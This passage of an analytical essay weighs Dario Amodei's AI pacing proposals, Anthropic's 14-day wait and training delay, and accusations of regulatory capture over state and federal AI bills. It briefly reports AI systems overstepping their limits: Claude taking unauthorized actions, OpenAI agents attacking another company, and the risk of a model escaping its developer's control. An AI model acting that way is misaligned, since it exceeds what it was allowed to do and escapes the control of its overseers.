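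The chances of an agreement with China are hard to judge. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step that shows they can agree on something. Amodei thinks a looser slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would adopt controls and constrain China through export and security measures, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

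### How much time the voluntary steps buy

Anthropic changed its conduct in the autumn, contrary to ControlAI's prediction. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work at the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such temporary changes a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

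Amodei announced two further steps on 30 November. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Meanwhile, it is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and related work, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

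The 14-day wait is a much shorter version of one that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer, which would last 60 to 90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, humanity would gain 84 days. On the same assumptions, the waits Amodei wants in law would gain 360 to 540 days.

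Häggström chose these assumptions to be generous, and the totals are too high. During a wait, Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. They can also run experiments, collect data and prepare the next training run, then set the new model to work on the backlog. The wait therefore deprives Anthropic only of the extra help that the new model would have given in those two weeks. Competitors lose nothing, because the wait applies only to Anthropic.

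Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has modelled what is left after allowing for continued work. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates with wide uncertainty. He assumes the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

| Waiting period | Six generations, all progress stopped | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
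|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 6 × 14 = 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (proposed law) | 6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay is longer than the 14-day wait but probably matters less. Because Anthropic's other research continues throughout, Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model understates the effect a little. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", since American companies are so close together and are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. It may well be a substantial commercial sacrifice, but investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news could have moved them.

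Häggström mainly objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait alone. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei can reply that the delay gains the world nothing if a rival overtakes Anthropic during the wait. Whether Häggström's principle applies therefore depends on whether others would go ahead at the same speed.

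Lifland would not be satisfied even if every American company adopted the longer wait. He thinks Amodei believes that careful choices in the United States can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei would pause only if China took part. If China would respond to an American pause by negotiating, Amodei's condition gives up the best chance of a deal. But if China would use the time to catch up, Lifland's plan gives up part of a lead that may be only six months long.

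### Would the race be slower without Anthropic?

Nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic, so the evidence is indirect. The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway and started the commercial race, which supports Amodei's claim that abstaining doesn't stop others. But this was one company quietly holding back for about six months, so it is poor evidence of what rivals would do if a market leader stopped publicly and explained why.

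The timing of releases since then shows that the companies watch each other closely. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and the two companies again released models on the same day in February 2026. Such competition can bring a launch forward by days or weeks, but it is weak evidence of how fast the underlying research moves, because each model takes months to prepare.

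If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, removing Anthropic's models would set the frontier back by a few months at most, provided that its rivals kept to their present pace. They might slow down, because some of their urgency comes from the need to keep up with Anthropic, which METR found was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At least one rival has already slowed down for its own reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) while it studied signs of misalignment, according to the journalist Heath (2026). That weakens the assumption that competitors will never slow down, though OpenAI acted only after its own agents had attacked another company.

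The record on copied safety practices is better for Amodei, with some qualifications. In December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a similar framework, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such documents, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Companies can also copy weaknesses. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival operated without them, OpenAI adopted a similar clause. The Express Tribune reported that Sam Altman, who is OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk more recently endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, but endorsing it is much easier than delaying a model.

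Anthropic has also drawn a great deal of money into AI development. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) notes that the company had just completed a $65 billion funding round when it raised the option of a pause in early June 2026. Without Anthropic, some of that money would have gone to OpenAI or Google, and in the short run the companies are competing for a limited supply of chips, so some of the computing power Anthropic buys would otherwise go to its rivals. Over several years, though, its spending encourages manufacturers to build more factories and investors to fund more laboratories. This is probably the main way Anthropic speeds up the field, and waiting a few weeks after each new model does very little to offset it.

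## Do his policy proposals seek regulatory capture?

The classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A handful of firms gain a great deal from a rule that keeps out competitors, so they lobby for it, while each customer loses too little to bother resisting. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and had not let in a new major carrier since 1938, and the butter industry's wish to suppress margarine.

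Amodei's June 2026 proposal also borrows from aviation, but his model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that aircraft are safe and does not limit how many companies can enter the market. Industry can capture a safety agency too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

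An AI safety law could serve Anthropic by imposing fixed costs that small developers cannot afford, or by restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with Claude. It could also let people paid by the industry write and check the standards. Sacks and some other investors complain about costs and competition, while many AI safety advocates complain about weak standards and usually want the opposite of what Sacks wants.

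### Sacks's charge and the exemption for small firms

When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, he also blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that month in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of start-ups and that harming them "makes no sense for us". He added that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

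His point about customers answers only part of the charge. It applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but regulatory capture concerns competitors, such as start-ups that train their own frontier models. The exemption is the better reply, and he relied on it again in August 2026, in an exchange with Sacks and the technology investor Gavin Baker over whether he wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Baker also gave a hearsay account of what Amodei had supposedly said in private. Anthropic denies it, and Amodei's published proposals are better evidence of what he wants.

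To see how much the exemption matters, suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year, an invented figure. A firm earning $50 million would pay 20% of its revenue, while Anthropic would pay about 0.015%, based on its third-quarter revenue of $68 billion at an annual rate. With SB 53's threshold, firms earning $50 million or $499 million would pay nothing. A firm earning $501 million would pay the full $10 million, or 2% of its revenue, about 136 times Anthropic's share.

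The threshold therefore protects start-ups, as Amodei says, and puts the heaviest relative burden on mid-sized developers, which are the most likely to become serious rivals. But 2% would hardly stop a company that can afford to train a frontier model, and SB 53 probably costs much less than $10 million, because it mainly requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. The exemption is also a little narrower than Amodei describes, because a smaller company that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must still publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

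In his June 2026 essay, Amodei based the threshold on the computing power used to train a model, which would exempt a different set of firms. A start-up with little revenue but billions of dollars from investors could cross that threshold and have to bear the full cost of testing, though a company that can afford such a training run could probably afford the tests.

### Open-weight models

The suspicion that Anthropic wants to restrict competitors has more support in the case of open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits that the Trump administration was considering on these models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, said that it opposed a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, countered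 that the company still wanted to ban everything that makes them good.

Two parts of Amodei's June proposal are hard to apply to open models. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, and he wants developers to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. But nobody can reverse a release once thousands of people have downloaded the model, and a developer can't protect weights that it gives away. Lawmakers would have to exempt open models above the threshold or accept something close to a ban on them.

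A near-ban would benefit Anthropic. It would also follow from Amodei's view of the danger, since being able to withdraw a model matters a great deal if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Because his stated reasons and Anthropic's commercial interest both support the same policy, we can't tell from the policy which of them motivates him. Nvidia also has an interest, because it sells chips to the companies that run open models.

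### What Anthropic has asked for

| Measure | What Anthropic asked for | Whom it binds | Effect on Anthropic against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Amendments removing enforcement before harm occurs and a new state agency; then cautious support | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Little or no advantage; Anthropic was much smaller than its main rivals |
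| SB 53, California, 2025 | A stronger bill, with an exemption for smaller firms | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Slight help, because Anthropic already published its safety rules |
| RAISE Act, New York | Criticised the reporting deadline and fines in 2025; later helped to pass it | Large frontier developers | Slight help, for the same reason |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Helped to pass it | Frontier developers | Roughly neutral among the largest companies |
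| Aviation-style testing, June 2026 | Compulsory outside tests and a government power to block releases | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Mixed: it could delay Claude, but it weighs more on small and open-weight developers |
| Leaked federal draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluation, a court order to block a model, and an override of state laws | Frontier developers | Helps all the large developers against regulators |
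| Five principles, November 2026 | Risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing | Frontier developers | Slows the leader most, but could also preserve its lead |

Amodei gave his own account of this record in early December 2026, in a long reply on X to an AI safety advocate. The news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) published the full text in Chinese in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that every large AI company detested SB 1047, and that one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose it. He also said that Anthropic had since fought several attempts in Congress to override state laws and had funded opposition to Leading the Future, a campaign group that resists AI regulation. He believed this was partly why some government departments had been hostile to the company.

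The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. If such laws kept out newcomers, they would protect all the large developers about equally, so OpenAI and Google should want them too. Their opposition suggests that they expect the rules to hurt them more than any protection would help.

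This evidence doesn't refute a narrower version of the charge, because a company can gain from a rule that costs its rivals more. Anthropic had published a safety policy long before SB 53 required one, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had too, so its advantage over them was small. The pacing rules are harder to judge. A compulsory wait would hold back whichever company is closest to recursive self-improvement and let others catch up, but a general slowdown could keep today's leaders in front.

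### The complaint that Anthropic weakens regulation

Safety advocates have a different complaint. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* said that if his warnings are right, his plan to start with transparency and add binding rules later is a "negligently risky bet". It also accused Anthropic of watering down past bills.

The main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of very expensive models adopt safety plans and answer to the state for them. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and to drop a proposed agency for frontier models. Amodei says he wrote most of the letter proposing amendments himself, after reading the bill for hours a day for weeks, because he thought the governor would veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral. Anthropic then gave the amended bill cautious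 support, and Amodei telephoned the governor, Gavin Newsom, who still vetoed it. The amendments weakened the bill, but the veto supports Amodei's judgement that the original would have been vetoed too.

His account of SB 53 is similar. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he told Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill and was "not the limiting factor". The company was less helpful at first on New York's RAISE Act. Its co-founder Jack Clark objected in 2025 that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. This objection fits a company that wants lighter rules better than one trying to burden small competitors.

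### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. The bill would have created a system of independent evaluators, who would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

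Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that the evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft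 did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would also have overridden state laws, which is known as federal preemption, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would probably become harder. Hashim did find parts of the draft, including its rules on company security and automated AI research, better than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress.

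Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft, saying it put the company's June framework into legal language. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and compared the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. The damage threshold came from California law. He accepted that the preemption language needed revision and that the threshold probably needed reconsidering.

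Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a mistake with frontier AI, unlike an ordinary workplace hazard, may be impossible to undo. He wrote that even under workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without warning the employer. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also worried that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

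Anthropic did have reason to fear arbitrary power. Mowshowitz says the government had already forced Anthropic's model Fable 5 offline in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and Hashim attributes the draft to a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration. That fear explains the demand for a court order, but not the self-certified evaluators or the ban on stricter state action, which would have made life easier for every frontier developer. The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's theory, since it would not obviously have hindered start-ups, but it comes close to what Stigler described, an industry writing lenient rules for itself.

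### Amodei's defence

In his December reply, Amodei accepted responsibility for the leaked draft. He wrote that its preemption was too broad and that Anthropic should not have packaged the text as something like a complete bill. He had not read it, because the company was not yet seriously trying to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

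Amodei's explanation is believable, but it doesn't fit well with what Anthropic said in October, when a spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei now describes it as less than a first draft. His explanation makes deliberate capture less likely, but it is also an admission that Anthropic, which calls legislation urgent, sent Congress a bill its chief executive had not looked at.

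Amodei also insisted that Anthropic has argued for the same things everywhere, and promised to support federal rules that mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. But in October 2025 he had called a uniform federal approach "preferable to a patchwork of state laws", and a federal minimum would leave that patchwork in place. His position on preemption has moved towards that of his critics.

On the court test, he argued that rules that sound lenient can be strict in practice. He wrote that agencies with unlimited power over releases often follow no disciplined process and may approve things too easily, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a court tend to be more rigorous. Having to give reasons may improve decisions, but the FAA can keep an uncertified aircraft on the ground without winning a lawsuit. The manufacturer must satisfy the agency first and can challenge a refusal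 afterwards, so the agency still has to be able to defend its reasons. Amodei's argument supports letting courts review a decision to block a model much more than it supports making the government win in court before it can act.

He wrote that he had read public choice theory, the economics of political self-interest, while working on SB 1047. He concluded that regulatory capture is real in some industries, but that critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes almost no sense. He called this the short answer and did not elaborate. He conceded that Anthropic is not free of bias, but asked safety advocates not to dismiss its views automatically, since it has experience training and releasing models.

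### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, the political scientist Dave Karpf argued that the companies hosting such evaluators would capture them unless they had the force of government behind them. This could happen without bribery, because an evaluator whose access depends on the host's goodwill has a reason to phrase criticism gently, and a company that dislikes the criticism can end the arrangement.

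Amodei partly met this objection in November, when he made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for legislation. By then Anthropic had begun working with some voluntarily. A legal right of access would stop a company from removing its evaluators at will. But legal powers are not always enough. A 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners, many of them stationed inside the banks they supervised, had been too deferential to those banks before the financial crisis. Evaluators in AI companies would face the same pressure to defer, and it would be worse if the companies also chose and paid them, as Anthropic's October draft would have allowed.
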